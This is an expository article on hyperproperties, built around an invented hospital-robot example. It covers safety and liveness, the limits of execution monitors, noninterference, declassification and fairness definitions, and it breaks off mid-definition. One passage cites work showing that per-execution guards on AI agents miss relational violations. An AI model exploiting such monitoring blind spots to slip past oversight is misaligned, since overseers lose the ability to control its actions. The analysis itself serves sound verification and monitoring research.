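# Hyperproperties of plans: what no check of a single execution can establish

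## What is the difference between a property of one execution and a property of a plan?

In computer science, a hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a system's possible runs. The older notion is the trace property, a requirement that each run meets or breaks by itself. Clarkson and Schneider (2008) coined the term "hyperproperty" in *Hyperproperties* with security policies in mind. One such policy is "Users without clearance learn nothing about secret data", and nobody can tell from one run whether a system satisfies it. The same difficulty arises for any plan that has to work in circumstances its author does not control. *Hyperproperties for Robotics* (2019) applies the idea to robots: whether a path is optimal, robust or private depends on how it compares with other possible paths, but the formal languages that roboticists commonly use describe one path at a time.

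### A robot with a parcel

A plan is a rule that determines the next action from the observations made so far. The simplest case is a fixed list of actions. The world state is the set of facts outside the plan's control that hold when someone carries it out, including the plan's inputs. An execution, or trace in formal texts, is the sequence of states and actions that results from carrying out the plan once.

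In an invented example, a hospital robot collects a parcel, takes the lift, delivers the parcel to a ward, and posts its arrival time on a public board. Three facts vary between errands: whether the parcel goes to ward 1 or ward 2, whether the lift works, and whether the patient's diagnosis is ordinary or infectious. Anybody in the building can find out the first two, but the diagnosis is secret. If the lift works and the diagnosis is ordinary, the robot arrives at minute 4 in ward 1 and at minute 5 in ward 2. If the lift works and the diagnosis is infectious, it takes a detour and arrives 2 minutes later. If the lift is out of order, the robot waits at the lift doors forever.

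Three yes/no facts make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 world states. The plan is deterministic, so each world state leads to exactly one execution.

| Execution | Ward (public) | Lift (public) | Diagnosis (secret) | Time on the board | Delivery by minute 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | working | ordinary | minute 4 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | working | infectious | minute 6 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | working | ordinary | minute 5 | yes |
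| 4 | 2 | working | infectious | minute 7 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | out | ordinary | none | no |
| 6 | 1 | out | infectious | none | no |
| 7 | 2 | out | ordinary | none | no |
| 8 | 2 | out | infectious | none | no |

The hospital has two requirements:

- **Requirement A:** the robot delivers the parcel by minute 10.
- **Requirement B:** the time on the board does not depend on the diagnosis.

The last column of the table gives the answer to A for each execution. B has no column because answering it requires comparing executions. Executions 1 and 2 have the same ward and lift, but the board shows minute 4 in one and minute 6 in the other, so a visitor who knows how the robot behaves can infer the diagnosis from the board.

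The plan therefore fails both requirements, although the robot never does anything forbidden. Hospital rules permit it to pick up a parcel, take the detour, ride the lift, post a time, and wait. A step check, which approves or rejects one action given the state in which the robot takes it, approves every action in all eight rows. A more capable monitor would remember everything the robot had done so far on this errand. According to *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), even such a monitor, which observes only the steps of the current execution, has too little information to predict which other executions were possible.

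### Trace properties, safety and liveness

Formally, a trace property is a set of executions, namely the acceptable ones. Executions are usually defined to be infinite. If a program stops, its final state repeats forever, so a robot that has delivered its parcel and parked still has an infinite execution. Let T be the set of executions that a plan can produce, and let P be a trace property. The plan satisfies P when T ⊆ P, that is, when every execution it can produce is acceptable. Requirement A is a trace property that contains executions 1 to 4 of the eight in the table. The plan fails it because T also contains executions 5 to 8.

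The two most important kinds of trace property are safety and liveness. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a safety property as one that rules out some "bad thing" and a liveness property as one that demands some "good thing". At a pharmacy counter, "the pharmacist serves customers in the order they arrived" is a safety property, where the bad thing is serving somebody out of turn. "The pharmacist eventually serves every customer" is a liveness property.

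The exact definitions turn on what a finite beginning of an execution can settle:

- P is a **safety property** if every execution outside P has a finite beginning after which no continuation leads back into P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later can repair it.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that lies in P. However long the customer has waited, the pharmacist might still call the next number.

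By this test, requirement A is a safety property, although it sounds like a demand for something good. Once minute 10 has passed without a delivery, the violation can be observed and is permanent. Without the deadline, the robot only has to deliver eventually, and the requirement becomes a liveness property. Executions 5 to 8 violate this version too, but however long an observer watches the robot stand at the lift doors, the observed part of the execution never rules out a later delivery.

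Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "The pharmacist serves everyone, and in order of arrival." Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained in words. For a trace property P, let S contain every execution whose finite beginnings are each also the beginning of some execution in P. S is a safety property that includes all of P. Let L contain every execution except those in S but not in P. The executions in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because any finite beginning can be continued to an execution in L. If some execution in P shares the beginning, the beginning can continue as that execution does. Otherwise, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

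Separating safety from liveness is useful because the two need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever, such as the number of customers still ahead in the queue. Leslie Lamport, who introduced the two notions, notes in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that any safety property becomes an invariant once the state includes enough extra variables, such as a record of what has happened so far. A step check with enough memory can therefore detect any violation of a safety property in the execution it monitors, but it has no access to the other executions needed to check requirement B.

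### Hyperproperties and the lift

Whether execution 2 is acceptable under requirement B depends on what else the plan can do. Arrival at minute 6 reveals the diagnosis if ordinary parcels arrive at minute 4, but reveals nothing if every parcel for ward 1 arrives at minute 6. We therefore have to judge whole sets of executions rather than individual ones. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider 2009, revised version) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of executions. Each member is a set that the policy permits as a plan's full set of executions. A plan whose set of executions is T satisfies the hyperproperty H when T is a member of H, written T ∈ H.

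Trace properties keep their place in this scheme. For a given trace property P there is exactly one hyperproperty that the same plans satisfy. A plan satisfies P when T ⊆ P, so the matching hyperproperty has to contain every subset of P and nothing else. Clarkson and Schneider call this set of all subsets the lift of P and write it [P]. If P consists of two executions a and b, its lift has four members: {a, b}, {a}, {b} and the empty set. (The empty set is there for mathematical tidiness. No system corresponds to it, since a system has at least one execution.)

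The robot's eight executions form 2⁸ = 256 different sets. Requirement A accepts executions 1 to 4, and its lift contains the 2⁴ = 16 subsets of those four. The plan's set contains all eight executions, so it is not one of the 16. If the hospital could guarantee a working elevator, the plan would produce only the set {1, 2, 3, 4}, which is one of the 16.

A set of executions satisfies requirement B unless it contains both 1 and 2, or both 3 and 4. Each of these pairs leaves three allowed choices (neither execution, only the first, or only the second). The four executions with a broken lift all leave the board empty, so any of their 16 subsets is allowed. Altogether, 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 of the 256 sets satisfy B. The plan's full set violates B, and so does {1, 2, 3, 4}, so guaranteeing that the lift works would make the plan satisfy A but not B. B is also not equivalent to any trace property,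 because a trace property that allows n executions is satisfied by exactly 2ⁿ sets, and 144 is not a power of two.

A relational requirement is a hyperproperty that, like B, cannot be replaced by a test of each execution by itself. Both A and B apply to the whole plan, and both may require checking all eight executions. A checker can test each execution for A without keeping a record of the others, but it has to compare executions to check B.

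Relational requirements need not involve secrets. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service contract. "In each execution, the mean response time is less than a second" is a trace property, while "the mean response time over all executions is less than a second" is not, because enough quick executions can make up for a slow one. Suppose the hospital asks for a mean delivery time of at most 6 minutes while the lift works, counting the four cases equally. The times 4, 6, 5 and 7 average 5.5, so the plan passes even though execution 4 takes 7 minutes. Now suppose the hospital starts to use the robot for infectious parcels only. Executions 2 and 4 remain, their mean is 6.5, and the plan fails although no delivery has become slower. This cannot happen with a trace property, because its lift contains every subset of the executions it allows, so a plan that satisfies it still satisfies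 it when some of its executions drop out.

Clarkson and Schneider argued in the 2008 version of their paper that sets of sets of sets of executions would express nothing more than hyperproperties do. However intricate a requirement is, each system either satisfies it or fails it, and the set of all systems that satisfy it is already a hyperproperty. The argument assumes that a set of executions captures everything relevant about a system. In the revised version, they encode several other models of systems, including probabilistic ones, as sets of executions, and leave open whether some model cannot be encoded this way.

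### Where the idea came from

The terms safety and liveness come from attempts to prove programs correct. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) considered programs whose processes run at once and can interleave their steps in too many orders to test exhaustively. He divided the statements to be proved into those saying that something will not happen (safety) and those saying that something must happen (liveness). In his opening example, he proved that a producer putting messages into a buffer never writes to it when it is full, and that a consumer taking them out never reads from it when it is empty. In 2024, Lamport described safety and liveness as generalisations of two things Robert Floyd had proved about single-process programs ten years before the 1977 paper: that a program can stop only in a correct final state, and that it does stop. The definitions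 remained informal until Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984 and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985. Under these rigorous definitions, a correctness property is something true or false of an individual execution.

Security did not fit that definition. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had formulated noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Requirement B is a small instance of it. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, counts noninterference among several hyperproperties that people studied long before the word existed. Another is robustness, the engineering requirement that a disturbance should not push a system far from the course it would otherwise have taken.

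In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) considered confidentiality policies that require anything an outsider sees to be compatible with anything the secret users might have done. He concluded that such policies are sets of sets of executions, and he credited a colleague, Jim Gray, with first pointing out to him that they are not trace properties. Martín Abadi and Lamport had already noticed that average response time over all possible executions is not a property of single executions, but this did not trouble them much because the average over one long execution approximates it. McLean doubted that confidentiality has a similarly convenient approximation.

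In 2008, Clarkson and Schneider generalized McLean's work, which had treated one family of security policies. They covered every requirement on systems that can be represented as sets of executions, named the whole class hyperproperties, and extended safety and liveness to it, along with the theorem that every member is a combination of the two. Their first version called a set of executions a "property", and the term "trace property" came with the revision they published in a journal in 2010. They did not yet offer a formal language for writing hyperproperties. Clarkson and other colleagues supplied one in 2014 with HyperLTL, which adds "for every execution" and "for some execution" to a standard logic of time. *Hyperproperties for Robotics* uses HyperLTL to state what a robot's plan has to achieve.

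## Why does approving every step of one expected execution leave the plan unproved?

Suppose a safety officer at the hospital follows the robot through execution 1, the expected case, in which the parcel is for ward 1, the lift works and the diagnosis is ordinary. She approves each action as the robot takes it, and the robot delivers at minute 4, but the plan still breaks both of the hospital's requirements.

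Her check misses the failure of requirement A (delivery by minute 10) because A fails only when the lift is out, and she never saw the robot without a working lift. It misses the failure of requirement B (the time on the board does not depend on the diagnosis) because B fails through a difference between executions 1 and 2, and neither breaks B alone. Watching more errands could, in principle, reveal the failure of A. But even if she follows all eight errands, she will miss the failure of B as long as she judges each errand by itself.

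### Coverage

One execution is enough to refute A. If the officer comes on a day when the lift is out, she can refute A by watching the robot until minute 10. But no single execution, however closely she studies it, can establish A for a plan that has other executions.

We can prove this by comparing the original plan with a second one that differs at one point. If the lift is out, the robot uses a ramp, which takes 2 extra minutes. The slowest errand under this ramp plan is delivering an infectious parcel to ward 2 with the lift out, and that parcel arrives at minute 7 + 2 = 9. The ramp plan therefore satisfies A in all eight world states, while the original plan satisfies it in four.

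As long as the lift works, the two plans produce the same executions, step for step. A check of execution 1 alone has the same information about both plans, so it gives both the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of them. If it approves, it approves a plan that strands parcels at the lift doors, and if it rejects, it raises a false alarm by rejecting the ramp plan, whose behaviour meets the requirement. This holds whether the checker is an officer, a committee or a program with perfect memory. Tossing a coin does no better, since both plans then have the same chance of approval.

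The argument also works for larger samples. If the officer has watched seven of the eight executions, another plan can match the original on those seven and differ on the eighth, provided the robot can tell that world state from the rest. Once she has watched all eight, no such plan exists, and she can determine whether A holds by checking that the parcel arrived in time in each execution.

### Comparison

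For requirement B, the officer could watch all eight executions but judge each one before seeing the next, keeping no notes. Two more plans show why this check fails. The direct plan sends every parcel by the short route and reaches ward 1 at minute 4 and ward 2 at minute 5, whatever the diagnosis. The detour plan sends every parcel by the long route and arrives at minutes 6 and 7. Both plans have the robot wait at the doors if the lift is out, and both satisfy B.

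A check without false alarms must accept every execution that either plan can produce. The direct plan produces executions 1, 3, 5 and 7 from the original table when the diagnosis is ordinary, and the detour plan produces executions 2, 4, 6 and 8 when it is infectious, so the check must accept all eight. These eight are also the executions of the original plan, which reveals the diagnosis by treating ordinary parcels as the direct plan does and infectious ones as the detour plan does. The check therefore misses the violation even when it is applied to every execution the robot can produce.

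*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of reasoning to prove that if a guard judges an AI agent's executions one at a time and never raises a false alarm, it detects no violation of this type.

If the officer will not compare executions, she can still guarantee B by accepting some false alarms. She might refuse any plan in which the robot ever takes the detour. "The robot never takes the detour" is a trace property, so she can check it one execution at a time, and among the eight executions it guarantees B. But it also rules out the detour plan, which had nothing wrong with it. Without executions 2 and 4, six executions remain, and they form 2⁶ = 64 sets. Since 144 sets satisfy B, the ban rejects 80 that do. The strictest policy, forbidding every execution, would prevent any leak but also any delivery. According to *Enforceable Security Policies*,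 monitors meant to prevent information flow generally work by enforcing a stricter policy that implies the desired one.

The table compares several requirements on the robot. "Separately" means that the checker judges each execution without reference to the others.

| Requirement | Can one execution refute it? | Can one execution establish it? | Can checking all executions separately establish it? |
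|---|---|---|---|
| Safety property: delivery by minute 10 (A) | Yes, as soon as minute 10 has passed | No | Yes |
| Liveness property: delivery at some time | Only if the checker knows the whole infinite execution | No | Yes, with the same condition |
| Relational requirement: the board does not depend on the diagnosis (B) | No | No | No |
| A and B together | Yes, if it breaks A | No | No |
| Possibility: the robot is able to reach ward 2 by minute 5 | No | Yes | Yes |

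The entries for "can one execution establish it?" assume a plan with more than one execution. The last row is included because one execution can prove that something is possible. Execution 3 proves that the robot can reach ward 2 in five minutes, but not that it will do so next time.

### Monitors that can stop the robot

So far the officer has only watched, but a guard can also intervene. A guard is a program, model or person that approves or blocks an agent's actions while it works. Schneider proved in 2000 that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching the steps of one execution and halting the system when a violation is about to happen. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems are mechanisms of this kind.

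The proof uses three limits on the mechanism. The mechanism cannot observe what else the system could have done, so the policy has to be a trace property. It also cannot observe future steps, so it must reject an unacceptable beginning even if later steps could make up for it, because the system might stop before they occur. Finally, it must make any rejection after finitely many steps. A trace property that meets these conditions is a safety property, since every violation has a finite beginning that nothing later can repair.

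One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and it halts the program at the first attempt to send something afterwards. Such a monitor cannot enforce requirement B, because B is not a trace property, or "the robot delivers eventually", because that is a liveness property. Adding more monitors does not help, because together they enforce the conjunction of their policies, and a conjunction of safety properties is also a safety property.

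Schneider also spells out what has to be true for a monitor to enforce even a safety property:

- The monitor needs enough memory. Most real policies need little, but a rule that some number must always equal the sum of all its earlier values needs more and more as the execution goes on.
- The system must not be able to tamper with the monitor or hide steps from it.
- The monitor must be able to stop whatever would bring about the violation.

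Requirement A is a safety property that fails the last of these conditions. If the robot is standing at the lift doors at minute 9, a monitor can switch it off, but minute 10 will still pass without a delivery. Schneider makes the same point about a policy that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the policy counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, halting the system does prevent the violation. A monitor could enforce "the robot makes no eleventh move before it has delivered" by stopping the robot after its tenth move, but the ward would still not get its delivery.

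Halting an execution can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) found in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that even a later, narrower definition of this class included policies that no execution monitor can enforce.

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies, although Schneider thought it made no material difference whether a monitor stops the system or replaces a forbidden step with a permitted one. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved that monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others can also enforce some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. Such a monitor could secure requirement A by sending the robot up the ramp whenever the lift is out. However,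 it still checks one execution at a time, and Ligatti and colleagues conclude that it can enforce only trace properties. For example, it cannot enforce a policy that the cryptographic keys a program uses across all its executions should be evenly distributed.

They also expect a good monitor to leave the meaning of an execution unchanged if the execution already obeys the policy, which is the run-time counterpart of raising no false alarms. A monitor that held back every posting until minute 10 would hide the diagnosis from visitors, but it would also alter what the direct plan puts on the board, even though that plan already keeps the secret.

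Halting an execution can itself break a secrecy requirement. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) points out that an attacker may learn something from the fact that an execution stopped. Suppose a monitor enforces the ban on detours by switching the robot off at the turning. On a day when the lift works, ordinary parcels for ward 1 still put minute 4 on the board, but infectious ones now leave it empty. A visitor can read the diagnosis from the board as easily as before. The ban protects the secret only if the officer enforces it by refusing the plan before the robot sets out.

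A monitor that keeps records of earlier errands can detect that executions 1 and 2 differ once both have happened. For some requirements, though, even a complete record of the past is not enough. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) discusses the requirement that every execution look, to outsiders, like some execution that starts from a public state. If a recorded execution has no such lookalike, a later errand may still supply one, and even if every recorded execution has one, the next execution may not. A monitor that relies on finitely many observations therefore can never determine whether the requirement is met or violated.

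### How much random testing can establish

With eight world states, the officer can check the remaining ones in an afternoon. Real plans depend on many more facts, such as which doors are locked, which corridors are crowded and how full the battery is. Twenty yes/no facts give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 world states, so people usually test a random sample.

Suppose the hospital draws 3,000 world states at random, simulates the errand in each, and finds a delivery by minute 10 every time. There is a standard rule for what follows. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, give it as the Rule of Three: after n independent trials without a single occurrence of an event, 3/n is a good approximation to the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains where the 3 comes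 from. If the plan fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of completing 3,000 errands without a failure would have been less than 5%.

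This is useful, but 0.1% of 1,048,576 is still more than a thousand world states. If the plan fails in only one state, the 3,000 draws include it with a chance of about 3,000/1,048,576, or 0.3%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3.1 million random draws, three times the number of world states, because random draws often repeat. Checking every state once takes fewer runs. At one simulated errand per second, this takes about 12 days, but with 40 yes/no facts it would take about 35,000 years.

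The meaning of the 0.1% bound depends on how the hospital draws its sample. If it uses 3,000 real errands, the bound applies to real errands, as long as conditions stay the same. But suppose the lift is out on one errand in 10,000. The chance that it works throughout all 3,000 is then about 74%, so the original plan will probably pass, and parcels will be stranded the first time the lift breaks down. If the hospital instead gives every combination of facts the same chance, the lift is out in half of the draws, and the chance that ten draws all miss the fault is only 1 in 1,024. The failure rate in such a sample no longer indicates how often real errands will fail, so a hospital that wants to find rare faults and also estimate the real failure rate has to sample both ways.

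Random sampling is a poor way to test requirement B, because the officer needs two executions that agree on everything public and differ in the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is one of the 20 facts and the other 19 are public, each world state has exactly one such partner. Among 3,000 random draws there are about 4.5 million pairs, but each pair has only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being partners, so the officer can expect about four useful comparisons. If she instead draws 1,500 combinations of the public facts and runs each with both diagnoses, she gets 1,500 useful comparisons from the same 3,000 executions.

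### Reading the plan instead of watching it

One could reply that the officer can read the plan instead of watching the robot. If it contains the line "if the lift is out, wait at the doors", she knows that the plan breaks requirement A without waiting for an errand to go wrong.

The reply is correct and does not contradict the proofs, which concern checks that receive nothing but executions. The original plan and the ramp plan share execution 1, but their texts differ in the line that matters, so a reader has grounds for giving them different verdicts. Schneider explicitly left compilers and theorem-provers out of his class because they work from a description of the program and can draw conclusions about all its possible executions. Hamlen and colleagues treat analyzing a program before it runs as a separate method of enforcement. Virus scanners use this method, as does the Java virtual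 machine when it type-checks a program.

Reading a plan can prove something about the robot only if the plan is written down and the robot follows it. An experienced porter may have an excellent plan for every breakdown and never have written it down. Even for written programs, Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no algorithm can answer every question about what an arbitrary program will do. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that analyzing a program before it runs can enforce exactly those policies for which some algorithm can always correctly decide whether a program complies. The robot's plan has only eight world states, so it is simple enough that this limit doesn't matter.

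The officer can still miss the leak if she approves the text line by line, because she is then only checking individual steps. "If the diagnosis is infectious, take the detour" and "post the arrival time on the board" are each sensible instructions. To find the leak, she has to compare what the board would show for the same parcel under each diagnosis. The text gives her everything she needs for that comparison, but she still has to make it. For a longer plan, she would want a proof that covers every such pair of executions.

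## When must two executions of a plan agree? Secrecy, determinism and equal treatment

Requirement B has a form that it shares with requirements from quite different fields: for every two executions of a plan, if they agree on the inputs allowed to matter, they must also agree on what somebody observes. In symbols, for all t and t′ in T,

in(t) = in(t′) ⇒ out(t) = out(t′).

Here T is the plan's set of executions, in(t) is the inputs of t that are allowed to matter, and out(t) is what the observer sees of t. Different choices of in and out give secrecy, determinism and equal treatment, sometimes with "equal" relaxed to "similar".

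### The robot's four matched pairs

Requirement B allows the ward and the lift to matter, and the observer sees the time on the board. The robot's eight executions form 28 pairs. In 24 of them the ward or the lift differs, so B allows the times to differ too. In the other four, called matched pairs, the two executions agree on every input allowed to matter and differ in one that is not, here the diagnosis. Executions 1 and 2 differ on the board, as do 3 and 4, while 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, all leave it empty. Two of the matched pairs therefore show the leak, and either is enough to refute B. To establish B, the officer would need agreement in all four.

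The verdict depends on what she counts as allowed and as observed. The table applies other choices to the same eight executions.

| Inputs allowed to matter | What the visitor observes | Matched pairs | Pairs that expose a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, lift | Time on the board | 4 | 2 |
| Ward, lift | A tick if the parcel arrives | 4 | 0 |
| Lift | Time on the board | 12 | 6 |
| Ward, lift, diagnosis | Time on the board | 0 | 0 |

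In the third row the ward is secret too. Even the direct plan, which ignores the diagnosis, would fail, because minute 4 reveals ward 1 and minute 5 reveals ward 2. In the second row the plan passes, but only if visitors have no watches. A visitor who notes when the tick appears learns as much as he did from the old board, so the officer should have counted the time as observed.

Allowing more inputs to matter can only remove matched pairs, and showing the observer less can only remove disagreements, so a plan that passed before either change still passes after it. It is therefore easy to get a plan approved by weakening the requirement, and the hospital cannot use a theorem to determine whether it has weakened the requirement too far. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, divide the work into four stages: find out what security a community needs, express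 that as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. They consider only the last stage purely mathematical.

### Secrecy

Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference for a machine with several users, each of whom gives commands and sees outputs. A history w is a sequence of entries, each recording a user and a command. Let see(u, w) be what user u sees after the history w, and let purge(w) be what is left of w after one deletes every command given by a certain group. The group does not interfere with u if, for every history w,

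see(u, w) = see(u, purge(w)).

Suppose a doctor and a visitor use the same hospital information system. The doctor marks a patient as infectious, and the visitor then asks when he may come. If the system answers "2 to 4", but would answer "2 to 6" if the doctor's command were removed from the history, the doctor interferes with the visitor. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting it must not interfere with a user, that user must always be told that the file does not exist, whatever other people have done with it.

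Purging a history, which means deleting its secret commands, gives a second execution to compare with the first. The two have the same public commands, but the second has no secret ones. Comparing each history only with its purged version is enough to cover every comparison between histories that differ only in their secret commands. Suppose w and w′ are two such histories. Purging either one gives the same history v. If purging never changes what u sees, u sees the same after w as after v, and the same after w′ as after v, so w and w′ look the same to u.

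Clarkson and Schneider write the policy as a hyperproperty. The system must be a deterministic state machine, and for every execution t it must have an execution t′ with no secret inputs and the same public events as t.

The deletion test does not carry over directly to the robot, because every parcel has a diagnosis, which the officer can replace but not remove. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, distinguish the two situations. In one, the observer must not learn that a secret event occurred. In the other, he may know that a secret value exists but must not learn what it is. The robot's visitors know that each patient has a diagnosis, so requirement B is of the second type.

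Noninterference also allows some information to leak. Suppose a receptionist reads the doctor's note and then types a message to the visitor. Purging the doctor's commands leaves the receptionist's message in the history, although she would not have written it without the note. By the definition, then, the doctor does not interfere with the visitor. Goguen and Meseguer chose not to assume that interference passes from one user to the next, so a hospital can state a policy that lets information reach visitors only through the receptionist. They also set aside the problem of users who deduce secrets from information they are entitled to have.

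### Releasing part of a secret

Some systems must release some information about their secrets to be useful. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals that the password is something else. A statistical office that publishes an average salary reveals something about each salary in the average. Releasing such information on purpose is called declassification, and Sabelfeld and Sands survey ways of stating how much a system may release.

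A requirement can specify which secrets the observer must remain unable to tell apart. Suppose the secret is a whole number and the system may reveal whether it is odd or even. Then any two secrets that are both odd or both even must lead to the same visible output. A program that prints the remainder after division by 2 meets this requirement. A program that prints the remainder after division by 4 fails, because it prints different outputs for 1 and 3, which are both odd. Requiring the same output for all pairs of numbers gives ordinary noninterference, while requiring it only for pairs of equal numbers allows the program to reveal everything.

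The robot's hospital could do the same. Suppose it records two ordinary diagnoses, fracture and appendicitis, and two infectious ones, measles and tuberculosis. It decides that visitors may know whether a patient is infectious, since a sign on the door tells them anyway. The board must now show the same thing for measles as for tuberculosis, and the same thing for a fracture as for appendicitis, but it may differ between ordinary and infectious cases. The original plan now passes, although the robot's behavior hasn't changed. The plan would fail again if the robot took an even longer route for tuberculosis than for measles.

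A formal policy can release more than its author meant. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss delimited release, in which a programmer marks certain expressions as releasable. Two executions then have to look alike only if their starting states agree on their public parts and on the values of all marked expressions. Suppose the programmer marks the encrypted form of a secret. With a fixed key, different secrets have different encrypted forms, so the test never compares executions with different secrets. A program that publishes the encrypted form and then the secret itself therefore passes, because the definition does not account for how hard the cipher is to break.

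Sabelfeld and Sands also describe a shop that may reveal four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase, for its records. The policy does not specify who picks the digits, so an attacker can request a different four each time and learn all 16 in four purchases, each of which complies with the policy. They therefore classify policies by what is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They consider "why" as a possible further category, which would include limits on the purposes for which an AI assistant may use personal data.

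### Determinism

Goguen and Meseguer's definition assumes that a history determines what each user sees. This assumption fails for concurrent programs, which have several parts running at once. A scheduler decides which part takes the next step, so the same inputs can lead to many executions.

A weak requirement is that every visible result possible with one secret is also possible with any other, which is roughly the policy called generalized noninterference. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, show that a program can meet this requirement and still leak its secret. Their example has three instructions that may run in any order. One sets a public variable to true, one sets it to false, and one copies a secret true/false value into it. The program meets the requirement because the variable can end up either true or false whatever the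 secret is. But the last instruction to run decides the result. If each of the three is equally likely to come last, the variable ends up equal to the secret two times out of three, and a scheduler that always runs the copying instruction last reveals the secret every time.

Zdancewic and Myers use a stronger requirement, which they trace to McLean and to A. W. Roscoe. It is called observational determinism, and Clarkson and Schneider write it as follows. For all t and t′ in T,

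t[0] =L t′[0] ⇒ t ≈L t′.

The L stands for "low", the usual word for public. The left side means the two executions start in states whose public parts are equal, and the right side means the executions then look the same to a public observer. The system may make internal choices, as long as they don't change what this observer sees.

Full determinism, with exactly one execution for each world state, neither implies observational determinism nor follows from it. The original robot plan is fully deterministic, but executions 1 and 2 violate observational determinism. A robot that chooses at random between two corridors of equal length is not deterministic, but it satisfies observational determinism if visitors see only the board and nothing else affects the time. Zdancewic and Myers want to keep this freedom because a scheduler has to adapt to the computer's other work. They let a program write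 to two different variables in either order, but they rule out races, in which two parts of a program use the same variable in no fixed order and at least one changes it.

If the requirement is meant to protect secrets, it can reject plans that reveal none. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before every errand and takes the detour on heads, whatever the diagnosis. For ward 1 the board shows minute 4 half the time and minute 6 half the time, so a visitor learns nothing about the patient. The plan still violates observational determinism, because two errands with the same public start can look different. Accepting this plan while rejecting the three-instruction program would require comparing probabilities.

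It can also miss a leak, depending on the exact meaning of "look the same". Zdancewic and Myers compare the successive values of each variable only for as long as both executions keep producing new ones. This comparison misses the leak from the monitor that gave away the diagnosis by switching the robot off at the detour. The board stays empty in one execution, and in the other it is empty and then shows a time. The first sequence is a beginning of the second, so the two count as alike and the plan passes. Zdancewic and Myers knowingly accept these one-bit leaks because they would otherwise have to prove that every program finishes. They also leave out what somebody could learn by timing the program with a clock outside the computer.

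### Treating like cases alike

A rule that race must not influence hiring has the same form as requirement B, although nobody needs to keep an applicant's race secret. Qualifications may influence the decision, which is the observed outcome, and a matched pair is two applicants with equal qualifications and different races. However, two real applicants are hardly ever equal in everything relevant.

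Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore ask for similar treatment of similar people. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which is 0 if the two do not differ in any way that matters for the decision. A decision procedure M gives each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. The procedure is individually fair if, for every x and y,

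D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. One choice for D is the total variation distance, for which one adds up the differences between the two probabilities of each outcome and halves the sum.

Suppose a clinic awards places in a rehabilitation course by a score for medical need from 0 to 100, and the distance between two patients is the difference in their scores divided by 100. Patients with 69 and 71 points are 0.02 apart. If the clinic admits everyone with at least 70 points, the first patient has no chance of a place and the second is certain of one. The distance between their treatments is ½(|0 − 1| + |1 − 0|) = 1, which is more than 0.02, so the cut-off is unfair by this definition. If the clinic instead holds a lottery in which the chance of a place is the score divided by 100, the chances are 0.69 and 0.71, and the distance between treatments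 is ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02, the most the definition allows for these patients. The condition requires equal chances for patients at distance 0, as in the original scheme, but lets the treatments of other patients differ by up to the distance between them.

A clinic could also satisfy the condition by giving everybody the same chance regardless of need. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the procedure that costs the decision-maker least among all those that are fair, and they show that linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find it. (They also note that differential privacy, a guarantee for people whose data are in a database, is a special case of their condition.)

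Whether the condition ensures fair treatment depends on the distance. If doctors underestimate some patients' pain, those patients' need scores will be too low, and the lottery will treat them worse while still satisfying the condition. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the assumption that a suitable distance is available is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organization might propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

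### The same person with a different race

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) compares a person with the same person as she would have been if she had belonged to another group. This second execution never takes place, so calculating it requires a causal model. The model has observable variables V, background variables U that no observable variable causes, and equations F that determine each observable variable from its causes.

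Let A be the protected attribute, such as race, let X be the other observable features, and let Ŷ be the prediction on which somebody bases a decision. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every possible prediction y, and every other value a′ that the attribute could take,

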